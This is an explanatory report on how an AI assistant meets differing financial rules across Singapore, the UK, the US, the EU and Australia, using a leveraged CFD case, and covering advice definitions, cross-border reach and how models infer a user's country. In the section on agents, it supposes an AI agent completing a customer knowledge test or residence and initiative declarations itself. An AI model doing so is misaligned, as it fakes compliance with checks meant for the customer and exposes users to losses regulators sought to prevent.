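# How one AI assistant can follow different countries' financial rules

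## Why the same financial question has different lawful answers

Financial regulation is the law that controls who may sell, advertise and advise on financial products, and on what terms. Most of it is national. A jurisdiction is a country, state or bloc with its own rules and authorities, and its rulebook is the set of financial rules in force there on a given date. Rulebooks overlap a good deal because regulators borrow from one another and negotiate common standards, but they differ on points an ordinary customer would notice, such as whether she may buy a product and how much she can lose on it.

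AI assistants such as ChatGPT use the same few models to serve people in many jurisdictions. If an assistant gives every user the same answer about a financial product, the answer will be wrong for some of them, and in some countries giving it may itself break the law.

A US citizen who lives in London might, while visiting Singapore, ask an assistant in Mandarin whether she should open a leveraged contract for difference, and then ask it to place the trade. She has a connection to all three countries, and her language doesn't show which country's rules apply, because people speak Mandarin in all of them.

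In a contract for difference (CFD), a customer and a provider agree that one will pay the other the change in price of a share, currency or commodity between the contract's opening and closing. The customer never owns the asset. CFDs are leveraged because the customer deposits only a fraction of the position's value, called the margin, but the gain or loss is calculated on the full value.

### One trade under three rulebooks

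*Understanding contracts for difference*, a guide from MoneySense, Singapore's national financial education programme, gives the example of a contract for difference (CFD) on 2,000 shares at $2 each. The position is worth $4,000, and with a 10% margin the customer puts down $400. Before charges, a five-cent rise in the share price earns her $100, or 25% of what she put down, and a five-cent fall loses her the same amount. If the company becomes worthless, she loses $4,000, ten times what she put down. Singapore lets ordinary members of the public take this risk once they have completed a Customer Knowledge Assessment, which comes before the account opens. Providers typically ask for a margin of 10% to 20% on shares, and Singapore's *Securities and Futures (Margin Requirements for Exempt Financial Institutions) Regulations 2018* require some of them to collect a minimum margin.

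The UK allows the same trade on tighter terms, set out in *COBS 22.5 Restrictions on the retail marketing, distribution and sale*, a section of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) handbook last updated on 26 June 2026. For a CFD on a share, a retail customer must put down at least 20%, which is $800 in the example. (For major currency pairs the minimum is 3.33%, or leverage of thirty to one.) If her net equity falls below half the required margin, the firm must close her positions as soon as market conditions allow. If the account holds only the $800 and the requirement stays at its opening level, that happens when the share drops below about $1.80. Her liability is also limited to the funds in the account, so if the company collapses overnight she loses $800 rather than $4,000. The FCA estimates that the UK protections keep nearly 400,000 people a year from risking more than their original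 stake, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA issues warnings to consumers and investors about contracts for differences*.

American law is harder to state, and websites often get it wrong. Section 2(e) of the Commodity Exchange Act, as published on the US government site govinfo, makes it unlawful for anyone except an "eligible contract participant" to enter into a swap outside a designated exchange. For an individual, that means roughly someone with more than $10 million invested. TradeInformer's *No, CFDs are not ‘banned’ in the US* quotes IOSCO, the global association of securities regulators, as explaining that a CFD may count as a swap or a "security-based swap", and that in either case a retail investor may get it only through a registered exchange. Providers usually sell CFDs directly to customers instead of through an exchange, which is why so many people call the American rule a ban.

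The answer also depends on the underlying asset. A swap on a single company's shares is generally a security-based swap, and under an official US text reproduced in vLex's *treatment of certain communications*, nobody may offer one to ordinary investors unless a registration statement is in effect. The rules for currencies are looser. In a 2016 survey, IOSCO found that every reporting jurisdiction, including the US, let firms sell off-exchange leveraged currency contracts to retail investors under the applicable regulations. The woman in Singapore has not said what her CFD should track, so an assistant cannot give her the American answer without asking.

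Section 2(e) also binds the person who enters the swap, whereas the UK section binds firms. Whether the American prohibition applies to a US citizen in London depends on the statute's territorial reach, but a broker may well decide the matter before any court does. Good Money Guide says an American cannot open an account with a UK CFD broker. *CFD Trading In The USA*, on the site DayTrading.com, says most CFD brokers refuse US *residents*. Both are consumer guides, so they are weak evidence of the law or of any one broker's policy. The difference between them matters for her because she is a US citizen but not a US resident.

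The American position also shifted on 3 November 2026, when the chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), Michael Selig, announced that registered exchanges could list perpetual futures on individual stocks. These contracts have no expiry date and often carry high leverage, so they offer much of what a share CFD does. The exchange Kalshi opened trading in several the same day, according to HedgeCo's *The CFTC Cleared Perpetual Futures on Individual U.S. Stocks to Trade* (2026). A group backed by the exchange company Cboe sued almost immediately, according to Law360's *CFTC Sued As It Allows Single-Stock Perp Contracts Trading*. Nine days after the announcement, Tupikova's *Kalshi Stock Perpetuals Face Suit as Judge Doubts CFTC Authority* (2026) reported that a judge thought the challengers would probably win but refused to halt trading. An assistant answering an American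 customer accurately in mid-November would therefore have said that she could buy a close substitute for a share CFD, but that a court might still undo the approval. The classification of CFDs may also change. In June, the CFTC and SEC's *Joint Request for Comment on Further Definition of “Swap” and “Security-Based Swap”* (2026) invited views on where to draw the line between the two regulators' jurisdictions.

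### Five kinds of rule

The CFD example is mostly about who may buy which products. Four other kinds of rule affect an assistant that talks about money, and a country can be strict on one and relaxed on another. Many of these are conduct rules, which govern how a firm must treat its customers.

Every country limits who may give financial advice, but countries differ on where they draw the regulatory perimeter, the line between activities that need a financial licence and those that do not. Britain looks at whether someone advises on a particular investment by way of business, while the US Investment Advisers Act covers those who advise for compensation. Whether an assistant is free or paid may therefore affect which side of the perimeter it falls on in New York, but not in London.

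Marketing rules govern what a firm may promote, even to someone who never buys. The FCA reminds British firms in its CFD section that they may not market cryptoasset derivatives to retail customers. In the US, however, the CFTC approved the first bitcoin perpetual contract on a regulated exchange earlier in 2026. An assistant that mentions such a contract as one option among several could be relaying ordinary market news to a user in Chicago, but if a British firm runs the assistant, saying the same thing to a user in Leeds could break the rules the firm must follow.

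Rules on which products a firm may sell to whom depend on the customer's category as well as her country. British retail customers can buy off-exchange share CFDs and American ones cannot, but a sufficiently wealthy American is an eligible contract participant and is exempt from the section 2(e) restriction. In the UK, a customer who qualifies as a "professional client" loses the retail protections, including the leverage limits. According to Lewis Silkin, the FCA has warned that some firms press customers to claim that status. An assistant that knows a user lives in London therefore still needs to know her category before it can describe her position.

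Disclosure rules set out what firms must tell customers. The FCA dictates the wording of the CFD warning and requires each provider to insert the percentage of its own retail accounts that lose money. The provider must recalculate that figure every three months, using the previous twelve months and including all fees and commissions. On a website, the warning must stay visible at the top of the screen as the customer scrolls. MoneySense warns Singapore's investors that they may lose more than they put in. That warning would be false for British retail customers, who cannot lose more than the funds in their trading account. A British warning given to a customer in Singapore would omit the risk of losing more than that.

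Finally, secrecy rules differ. An American bank that has reported a customer's transaction as suspicious may not tell the customer it has done so, while the main British offence of tipping off also requires that the disclosure be likely to prejudice an investigation. An assistant with access to account records could breach such a rule by accurately explaining why a payment is late.

### What goes wrong in three deployments

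The woman in Singapore can use the same model through different products, and the product determines what information the assistant has and who is responsible for its mistakes.

She might use a general-purpose assistant, an AI system offered to the public for any task and not built or supervised as a financial service. It may have little information about her beyond her message. Its most likely error is to give an answer that is right for somebody else, such as stating a British leverage limit as if it applied everywhere or saying flatly that Americans cannot trade CFDs. It can also go from explaining a product to recommending one, which may bring it within the regulatory perimeter.

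A licensed broker's assistant starts from better information, because the broker has already checked the customer's identity and address. The broker is the operator, the business that deploys a model in its own product and gives it standing instructions. Conduct rules apply to what the broker communicates, whether an employee or a model wrote it. In the UK, the assistant could put the broker in breach by leaving out the loss warning or by mentioning a bonus for new accounts, since the FCA bans such incentives (though it allows research tools). The assistant could also rely too heavily on the customer record, because a file that reads "UK resident, retail" doesn't show what passport she holds or where she is this week.

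When an agent executes transactions, an error can also become a financial position before anyone has read it. Agents that act on a user's behalf are now ordinary consumer products. Meta released its personal agent Muse on 8 September 2026, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked* (2026) reported that it topped Apple's free app chart. OpenAI launched its rival, Dots, later that month. According to InternetUA's *Meta та OpenAI просувають ШІ-агентів Muse і Dots для повсякденних завдань* (2026), both combine a language model with software that lets the model operate a computer and a browser for errands such as booking restaurant tables and buying gifts.

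Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported on 2 December that OpenAI had opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month, down from $100, and had extended them to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Dots can make purchases through any account the user connects. The reported uses are groceries and class bookings, not securities, but an agent that can fill in a web form and has a brokerage login would have most of what it technically needs to open a CFD. The same consumer product now operates under dozens of financial rulebooks. OpenAI also routes different Dots tasks to different underlying models, so the model that discusses a trade may not be the one that fills in the order.

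An agent that acts for a user can make errors that an assistant in a conversation cannot. Singapore's Customer Knowledge Assessment is a check on the customer, so an agent that filled in the form from its own stored information would defeat the purpose while appearing to comply. The same applies to a box declaring country of residence or professional status. After the trade, the provider may demand more margin within a day, and MoneySense warns that the provider may close the position without notice if the money does not arrive. An agent that opens a position and then goes idle exposes its user to this risk.

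### How a rule gets into a model's answer

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from the text before it. Its developer trains it by having a computer process an enormous body of text and adjust billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the predictions improve. What that text contained about CFDs affects the weights, but the weights don't store the rules as separate entries labelled by country and date. A model can therefore combine a Singapore margin requirement with a British loss limit in one fluent paragraph. When a user names no country, the model will often still answer using some country's rules, and that country is its jurisdiction default.

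A model's training text stops at a date called the training cutoff. A model with an October 2026 cutoff did not learn about the CFTC's decision on single-stock perpetuals in training, and the way it answers may not show that it lacks this information.

Developers and operators have several ways to give a model information that its weights lack. One is the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message. A London broker might use it to state that all customers are UK retail clients and to set out the required warning. The prompt is easy to change, but its usefulness depends on whether the operator's assumptions about who is asking are correct.

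Retrieval means fetching documents when a question is asked and giving them to the model with the question. This can get around the cutoff if the search finds the right country's current text, but it may not. For example, a search on whether Americans can trade CFDs may return secondary sources instead of the statute, such as Good Money Guide, which says they can't, or TradeInformer, which objects to the word "banned".

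Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A developer could use it to make a model ask where a user lives before discussing leverage. It suits lasting habits like this better than a margin figure, because the model would need retraining each time the figure changed.

### The steps from question to trade

To serve the woman in Singapore properly, an assistant and the software around it have to get a series of steps right. An early mistake usually makes the later steps wrong too. If there were five steps and each independently succeeded 95% of the time, all five would succeed only about 77% of the time.

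1. Work out whether the request is regulated, and whose law reaches it. Explaining what a CFD is, recommending one and placing the order may fall on different sides of the perimeter, and differently in each country.
2. Establish the facts that tie her to a country's law, known as connecting factors. Hers are residence in the UK, US citizenship, physical presence in Singapore and the place of her brokerage account, which she has not mentioned.
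3. Find the rule for that country, product and category of customer, and apply it. A CFD on the euro and a CFD on a single share can part ways here.
4. Deal with rules that differ. Sometimes following the stricter one satisfies both countries, and sometimes obeying one country means disobeying another.
5. Use the version in force on the fact date, the date of the event that decides which version applies. For single-stock perpetuals in the US, 2 November and 4 November 2026 give different answers.
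6. Before acting, check again that the facts still hold, and leave to her any declaration or test that the law requires of the customer in person.

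## When an assistant's answer is regulated, and by which country

A woman in Singapore asks an assistant for its opinion on a leveraged contract for difference (CFD), then asks it to place the trade. Whether either request involves a regulated activity depends on how a country defines that activity. Definitions of financial advice vary, so the same text can require a licence in Australia but not in France. Even when an answer counts as advice under British law, that law may not apply to a company in California answering a user in London.

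### What counts as advice

In the EU the main law is MiFID II, a 2014 directive on investment services. It defines investment advice as a personal recommendation to a client about transactions in financial instruments. Under a supplementary regulation, a recommendation is personal if the firm presents it as suitable for the client or bases it on the client's circumstances, and if it concerns a step such as buying, selling or holding a particular instrument. Recommendations that a firm issues only to the public are not personal. The regulation's preamble adds that a recommendation sent over the internet can be personal, which includes one made in a chat window.

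British law has two tests for whether investment advice is regulated. Under the wider one, Article 53 of the Regulated Activities Order covers advice to an investor on the merits of buying, selling or holding a particular investment. Saying "this share is a good buy at today's price" is enough, even if the adviser knows nothing about the investor. Since January 2018, most firms that already hold an FCA licence have had a narrower test, close to the EU's, and give regulated advice only when they make a personal recommendation. The wider test still applies to everyone else, including a technology company with no licence. Under either test, an adviser needs authorisation only if it carries on advising as a business. The Order also exempts newspapers and regularly updated information services whose main purpose is something other than advice or dealing.

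The US Investment Advisers Act of 1940 applies to anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation, whether directly or through publications. Congress excluded publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications "of general and regular circulation". The leading case on that exclusion is *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had barred Christopher Lowe from the advisory business after several criminal convictions, but he went on selling investment newsletters. The Supreme Court held that the exclusion protected him because his subscribers all got the same commentary and he had no person-to-person relationship with any of them.

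An assistant fits the exclusion for publishers badly because it writes a new answer for each user, often after the user has described their savings and plans. If the service is free, its provider might have a better argument that it receives no compensation, but SEC staff said in 1987 that any economic benefit counts, so income from advertising or referrals could be enough. The relevant American statute for a currency CFD is the Commodity Exchange Act, which has its own "commodity trading advisor" category and exclusion for publishers.

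Australia's definition is the widest of the four. Under the Corporations Act 2001, financial product advice includes any recommendation or opinion that is intended to influence a decision about a financial product, or that could reasonably be seen as intended to do so. A business that gives such advice ordinarily needs a licence, even if the advice is general. The advice becomes personal, and carries heavier duties, if the provider has considered at least one of the customer's objectives, financial situation and needs, or if a reasonable person might expect the provider to have done so.

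The High Court of Australia applied this test in 2021 to a telephone campaign by the bank Westpac. Staff had called customers and offered to move their pension savings from other providers into Westpac accounts. They said at the start that their advice was general, then asked what each customer hoped to gain, such as lower fees, and recommended the transfer. The court held unanimously that this was personal advice. Considering one of a customer's objectives was enough, even if staff did not weigh her whole position, and a reasonable customer could still expect that they had considered her answer despite the opening statement.

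That reasoning matters for an assistant that remembers past conversations. If a user mentioned last month that she was saving for a house, and the assistant now recommends a fund, she might well expect the recommendation to take that goal into account. The second half of the Australian test depends on what the customer might reasonably expect, so lawyers may not need to settle whether software "considers" anything.

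The table below applies the four definitions to an unlicensed provider whose user asks about shares in a company called Acme. It assumes the provider meets each country's business or compensation test.

| Answer | EU | UK | US | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A share is a stake in a company, and its price can fall to zero." | Information | Information | Information | Information |
| "Acme shares are a good buy at this price." | General recommendation, not investment advice | Advice on the merits | Advice, unless the publisher exclusion applies | General advice, which normally needs a licence |
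| "You need your savings for a house next year, so sell your Acme shares." | Investment advice | Advice on the merits | Advice, and the publisher exclusion probably fails | Personal advice |

Developers often want a model to ask about a user's debts and goals before it answers, because the answer will be better. Asking these questions can also move the answer from the second row to the third.

### The British argument about general-purpose assistants

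Most of the British dispute is about the business test. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit, while tools that a company builds specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside it. Under that view, two companies' products could use the same model and give the same answer about Acme, but only one company would need a licence.

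The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to examine how AI might change retail finance by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published on 6 July after 140 written submissions, concluded that the foundation of the regulatory perimeter was "broadly sound" because it covers activities whatever technology a firm uses. Mills worried, however, that general-purpose tools increasingly shape people's decisions without clearly carrying on a regulated activity. Only about 9% of British consumers get traditional regulated advice. Licensed firms can now also offer "targeted support", or recommendations for groups of customers with common characteristics, but an unlicensed assistant can tailor its answer to one person's circumstances. Licensed firms told Mills that the rules they must follow prevented them from offering similar help.

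Mills had not seen technology companies trying to make financial services a core business, but he expected the commercial incentives to change as providers add subscription tiers, referral arrangements and paid placement. A company that earns a fee when its assistant sends someone to a broker looks more like a financial intermediary than a company that sells a writing tool does.

The Review drew on an April 2026 survey of 5,026 consumers by the research company Yonder, according to CMS's *The Mills Review* (2026). The law firm A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) notes that just 16% said they used AI for their personal finances, mainly to summarise, explain and compare information. About 26% trusted general-purpose tools for financial advice, and one in five would let AI make decisions for them. When the survey described someone getting advice on investment options from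 a general-purpose tool, only 40% of respondents knew that there would be no formal route to redress. Yet 67% worried about a lack of protection if something went wrong, so many of the people who cared about protection did not know whether they had it.

In July the FCA questioned 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. About 80% of the less experienced respondents had used AI to help them invest, EconoTimes reports, and 44% of the younger ones wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) gives 40% for young investors. The usage figure is five times the one from April, partly because the July sample consisted of people already interested in investing.

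Mills recommended that the FCA review general-purpose models outside the perimeter within three to six months, a period that ends on 6 January 2027. The review would cover how the line between advice and guidance works in a conversation, how the business test applies to a tool with many uses, and when an assistant's answer counts as promoting or arranging an investment. The FCA would then amend its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or change nothing. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) notes that Mills did not recommend extending the perimeter now.

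He also suggested that the FCA seek stronger powers in the longer term, including under the Designated Activities Regime. That regime can bring a specific activity within FCA rules even if the provider is not otherwise regulated, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*. It could, for example, require general-purpose assistants to give risk warnings without requiring a full licence.

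The FCA responded on 19 October in a speech by its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). She said the regulator was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into existing work, and asked providers of general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers". EconoTimes reports no deadline for these. Three days later, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, told Professional Adviser that the FCA would not advocate legislative change on AI (*FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026). The FCA is therefore unlikely, for now, to ask the government to move the perimeter. Disclaimers could help people who didn't know they would have no redress, but would not give them any.

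Gareth Fatchett, a lawyer at FS Legal Solicitors, thinks the FCA has the law wrong. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), he describes asking several widely available models for financial advice and argues that the FCA's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny".

Article 53 offers some support for that side. Because an AI company without a licence falls under the wider British test, its assistant can give regulated advice without making a personal recommendation. Praising a named share to an investor would be enough, and the article does not specify that the adviser must be human. The best reply is that a company selling a general-purpose assistant is not in the business of advising on investments, even if some users ask about them. That is reasonable for a tool people mostly use for essays and computer code, but less so once the company adds a portfolio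 page, connects the assistant to brokerage accounts or advertises help with investing.

The FCA's view does not bind the courts, and a customer could bring a dispute to court without the FCA's involvement. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a customer can generally recover money she paid under an agreement that an unauthorised firm made in the course of a regulated activity. A user who had paid for a subscription and lost money after following the assistant's advice would have a reason to ask a court whether giving that advice was a regulated activity.

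### When the assistant acts

Whether an assistant is regulated is less disputed once it places trades. On 24 November the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for companies that build or use AI agents. Stan (2026) reports in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that the dividing line for regulation is where an agent stops giving information and starts acting. A company whose agent moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions has to work out which of those activities need approval.

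Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, lists payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may need authorisation. Calling the company a technology provider makes no difference, because Parliament decides which activities are regulated. The FCA acknowledged that the legal questions get harder when a model relies on personal context. It asked licensed firms to decide whether to accept payments ordered by an agent, and who would be liable if they did.

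An app that only presents financial information may later gain a function that makes it subject to regulation, as Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains, so the provider has to repeat the assessment when it adds features. If a user connected OpenAI's Dots to an account with a CFD broker, placing an order there could amount to arranging deals in investments, which Britain regulates separately from advice. The business test would still apply, but a company that offers to carry out trades would find it harder to say that investments are incidental to what it does.

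Regulators elsewhere have mostly addressed firms they already supervise. In May 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national supervisors, reminded investment firms that MiFID II still applies when they use AI to serve retail clients. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, sent its members a similar reminder the following month. Australia's regulator, ASIC, reviewed 23 licensed firms that year and found that some were adopting AI faster than they were updating their controls. In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' predictive software, but withdrew it in June 2025. ESMA also warned retail investors directly, in March 2025, about relying on AI tools that no financial authority has authorised. None of these steps settles whether a company like OpenAI needs a licence when its general-purpose assistant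 recommends a share.

### When a country's law reaches the conversation

An answer that counts as advice or promotion may involve a provider in one country, a user in another and a broker in a third. Each country has its own test for whether its rules apply to the answer.

Section 21 of the British Act prohibits anyone, in the course of business, from communicating an invitation or inducement to engage in investment activity, unless the communicator is authorised or an authorised firm has approved the content. If the communication comes from abroad, the ban applies only if it is "capable of having an effect in the United Kingdom". That test is easily met, so an American company's assistant that urges a user in Leeds to open a CFD account could meet it even if the company has no office or bank account in Britain. However, the FCA reads "inducement" as requiring a promotional element, so a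 neutral explanation of CFDs should stay outside the ban wherever the user is.

An accompanying order exempts from the ban most communications that a person receives outside the UK, and those that a firm directs only at people outside the UK. A firm can support its claim to the second exemption by saying whom the material is for and by having systems that stop people in the UK from acting on it. A separate exclusion lets a foreign firm with no permanent place of business in the UK advise a UK customer who approached it unsolicited, or after marketing that complied with section 21.

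The EU has a comparable exception, which lawyers call reverse solicitation. Under Article 42 of MiFID II, a firm from outside the EU needs no authorisation under the directive's branch rules to serve a retail client who sought out the service at her "own exclusive initiative". The exception doesn't apply if the firm, or anyone acting on its behalf, solicited her. Her request for one service doesn't entitle the firm to market new categories of product to her. Article 61 of MiCA, the EU's regulation on cryptoassets, has nearly the same exception for crypto services.

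ESMA's 2025 guidelines interpret the MiCA exception narrowly. Solicitation can take any form, including online advertising, sponsorship and posts by influencers, and a firm cannot qualify for the exception by having the client sign a statement that the idea was hers. ESMA had made the same point about MiFID II in 2021, after some firms asked clients to tick a box confirming their exclusive initiative. An agent that fills in forms for its user will tick this box like any other, so a supervisor has even less reason to accept the tick as evidence that the client acted on her own initiative.

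The SEC took a more forgiving approach in a 1998 release on offshore websites. Because Americans could read almost any site in the world, the SEC said it would not treat a foreign offer as taking place in the US for registration purposes if the site did not target Americans, though the release does not protect fraud. A foreign company could show that it was not targeting Americans by stating prominently that the offer was not for people in the US and by having procedures to prevent sales to them, such as checking an address before accepting an order. If an American lied about where he lived, the company could still rely on those procedures unless it had ignored signs that he lived in the US, such as a payment drawn on an American bank.

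An assistant's provider could adopt both measures, but they would work quite differently than on a website. A website shows everyone the same page, whereas an assistant may have information that a user wrote from Ohio five minutes ago. If it then describes an offshore broker's account to that user in detail, a general notice that the service is "not for US persons" would look unconvincing, and the provider may find it harder to claim it didn't know the user was in the US.

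The EU's top court faced a similar problem in consumer law. Its 2010 judgment in *Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof* concerned an Austrian resident who had booked a voyage on a freighter with a German company, and a German resident who refused to pay an Austrian hotel. In each case the court had to decide whether the business had "directed" its activity to the consumer's country. If it had, the consumer could rely on his home courts. The court held that a website being accessible from a country isn't enough, and that there must be evidence the business meant to deal with consumers there. The court's examples include giving a phone number with an international code, letting customers book in a foreign language or currency, using a domain name from outside the trader's own country, and paying a search engine to reach foreign consumers.

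*Pammer* decides where a consumer can sue and be sued, not who needs a financial licence, but its factors are still a useful check on an assistant. Models answer in dozens of languages because their training text contains them, so a reply in Polish is weak evidence that the provider was pursuing customers in Poland. Subscriptions priced in złoty, a Polish launch announcement and Polish advertising would be much stronger evidence, and large AI companies do similar things in many countries. Most of them would find it hard to deny that they direct the assistant as a whole to those countries, though they could still deny that they direct a financial service there.

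### Whose initiative is it when an assistant names a product?

Suppose a user in Milan asks an assistant where she can get more leverage than EU brokers allow, and it names a broker in the Bahamas. If she opens an account there, did she approach the broker on her own exclusive initiative?

If the assistant's provider has no connection with the broker, the client probably approached the broker on her own exclusive initiative. Article 42 removes the exception when the foreign firm, or someone acting for it, solicits the client, and here the broker did nothing. The assistant is more like a well-informed friend or a newspaper article than someone acting for the broker. A strict supervisor might argue that the initiative was not exclusively hers because software gave her the broker's name. The article's wording gives little support for that reading, which would also remove the exception whenever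 someone followed a friend's tip.

If the broker pays the provider a referral fee or buys placement in its answers, the provider looks like someone acting on the broker's behalf, and the broker would then lose the exception. This is one reason the business models Mills anticipated matter beyond Britain. The user may have no way of knowing about the payment, and in some products the model that wrote the answer would not have that information either.

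Brokers can also influence an assistant without paying its provider, by publishing pages that are likely to turn up in its searches. In *Pammer*, the court treated paying a search engine for visibility as evidence that a trader was directing its business at a country. ESMA's view of solicitation is broad enough that a supervisor could try to apply it to pages written for AI models, though it is uncertain whether that would succeed. A broker that published many pages in Italian about high leverage would be in a weaker position than one whose ordinary English website happened to come up.

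If the assistant belongs to the foreign broker, the broker has to control what the assistant brings up. An Italian client who asks about currency CFDs has started a conversation only about those, so the exception doesn't cover a different category of product that the assistant then suggests.

In all these versions, the exception concerns the broker's need for a licence. It doesn't excuse the assistant's provider from rules on its own advice, and MiFID II's definition of advice expressly includes recommendations that a client requests. The client's request may therefore protect the broker in the Bahamas but not the company whose assistant told her to go there.

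### The woman in Singapore

Her case involves three countries, and each kind of rule attaches to a different fact about her.

Her citizenship matters most for tax. The US taxes its citizens on their worldwide income wherever they live, so she has to report a profit on the CFD to the IRS. Britain taxes her as a resident, usually on the capital gain, and credits and the treaty between the two countries should prevent most double taxation. If her accounts outside the US together exceed $10,000 at any point in the year, she must also report them to the US Treasury. These obligations don't depend on where she was when she placed the trade, and a short visit to Singapore is unlikely to create any tax there.

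American product rules, by contrast, probably don't reach her if her account is with a British broker. Congress limited the Commodity Exchange Act's swap rules abroad to activities with a "direct and significant" connection to American commerce and to attempts at evasion. A similar limit applies to swaps on single companies' shares, which the SEC regulates. For cross-border swaps, both regulators' definitions of a "US person" cover individuals who reside in the US. She resides in London, so one trade with a London broker should fall outside the American retail ban.

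She is a US person for tax purposes but generally not for swaps, so software that stores a single yes-or-no field called "US person" will get one of them wrong. The tax rules can still affect the trade indirectly, because American law requires foreign brokers to identify and report accounts that US citizens hold. That gives a British broker a reason to turn her away even if the rules on the product don't.

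Whether British product rules apply depends on the broker. If a British broker accepts her as a retail customer, the British margin and loss limits protect her even while she is abroad. With a Singapore broker, she would trade on Singapore's looser terms. Her possible loss therefore depends more on where she holds the account than on her nationality or current location.

Marketing rules depend on where she reads the message. Because she is in Singapore, a promotional answer from an unlicensed American provider would probably fall within the British exemption for communications received abroad. But Singapore's Financial Advisers Act covers firms whose conduct is likely to induce people in Singapore to use their advisory services, and a provider that offers its assistant there may have difficulty arguing that this excludes visitors. If a licensed British broker runs the assistant instead, the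 FCA's conduct rules still apply to the broker while its London customer is abroad.

It is harder to determine whether the provider may advise her, because its location matters as well as hers. An American company that met the Investment Advisers Act's definition of an investment adviser could not avoid registration simply by advising someone overseas. American, British and Singaporean regulators might therefore all question a general-purpose provider about the same answer, each applying a different definition of advice. The safest useful answer would explain how CFDs work, how her protections depend on the broker's country, and that her citizenship affects her taxes. The assistant would then ask where her account is and what the CFD would track. Telling her to buy the CFD would raise the question in all three countries of whether the provider was giving regulated advice, and placing the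 order would also raise the question of whether it was arranging deals.

If she reopens the same chat in London the following week, her tax position and her broker's duties will not have changed, but the British exemption for messages received abroad will no longer cover the assistant's new replies.

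## How an assistant works out the user's country

An assistant can't observe most of the facts that tie the woman in Singapore to a country's law. It has her words and perhaps some data from her device or the business that operates the service, and has to infer the rest.

### What each signal can show

| Signal | Connecting factor it bears on | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | Whichever fact the user mentions | She may mention a fact that doesn't decide the question, or one that has since changed |
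| Operator's customer record | Residence, tax status, place of the account | It dates from the last check and may omit a second passport or a trip |
| Device or network location | Physical presence | Travellers and remote workers appear to live where they are, or where their employer's network is |
| Currency | Place of the account, sometimes residence | The US, Singapore, Canada and Australia all use a dollar sign |
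| Named institution or form | Residence, tax status or place of the account | People ask about foreign institutions and on behalf of relatives |
| Language | None directly | People speak most large languages in many countries |

An explicit statement is usually the best evidence of a user's country, but users often don't know which fact to state. If a user writes "I'm in Singapore", she leaves out the location of her account, which determines whether her losses have a limit. Some users give a false country on purpose, and honest statements go out of date. If the same user told the assistant last year that she lived in Boston and its memory feature saved this, the assistant may still treat her as an American resident.

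Network location comes from the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. According to OpenAI's *EU privacy policy*, the company uses it to estimate a device's general area, both for security and to give more accurate responses. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* warns that a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a server somewhere else, can distort the estimate. If the woman connects through her London employer's VPN, she will appear to be in London, which is not where she is but happens to match her residence.

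In March 2026 OpenAI also began letting users share their device's precise location, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Enables Location Sharing For More Localized Near Me Results* (2026). This helps with finding a nearby restaurant, but it would do little for a question about CFDs, because even an exact location doesn't reveal who the user's broker is.

*WildSEEK*, a study of real questions to chatbots (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), counts currencies, official forms and named institutions as clues to a user's country in its scoring rules. These clues can indicate either residence or citizenship. Someone who asks about her Individual Savings Account, a tax-free British product, probably lives in the UK, but someone who mentions the IRS may be an American citizen living anywhere.

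Language is the weakest of the six signals, yet it has a large effect on which country's rules a model uses.

### What models assume when nobody names a country

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) measured which jurisdiction seven models assumed by default. They wrote 60 short phrases about public rules and services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", without naming any country, statute or agency. A bilingual researcher produced matching English and Chinese versions. Four of the models came from American developers (Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash) and three from Chinese ones (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-Chat).

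Each model answered every phrase in both languages under three conditions, for a total of 2,520 answers. The first condition had no system prompt. The second had a prompt describing the model as a helpful assistant and instructing it to answer directly and concisely. The third had a prompt instructing it to give a single best answer.

An annotator fluent in both languages labelled each answer by the country whose laws or institutions it relied on, without knowing which model had written it. Answers that named several countries without choosing one got a separate label, and answers that gave only general principles got another. A second person relabelled 150 answers and agreed with the first on 83% of them. The kappa score, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.78.

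The table pools the published figures across all seven models.

| The answer relied on | English, no system prompt | English, one answer demanded | Chinese, no system prompt | Chinese, one answer demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rules | 24% | 74.5% | 1% | 2% |
| Chinese rules | 4% | 1% | 51% | 53.3% |
| Another single country's rules | 1% | 16% | under 1% | 1% |
| Several countries | 46% | under 1% | 12% | under 1% |
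| General principles | 25% | 8% | 36% | 43% |

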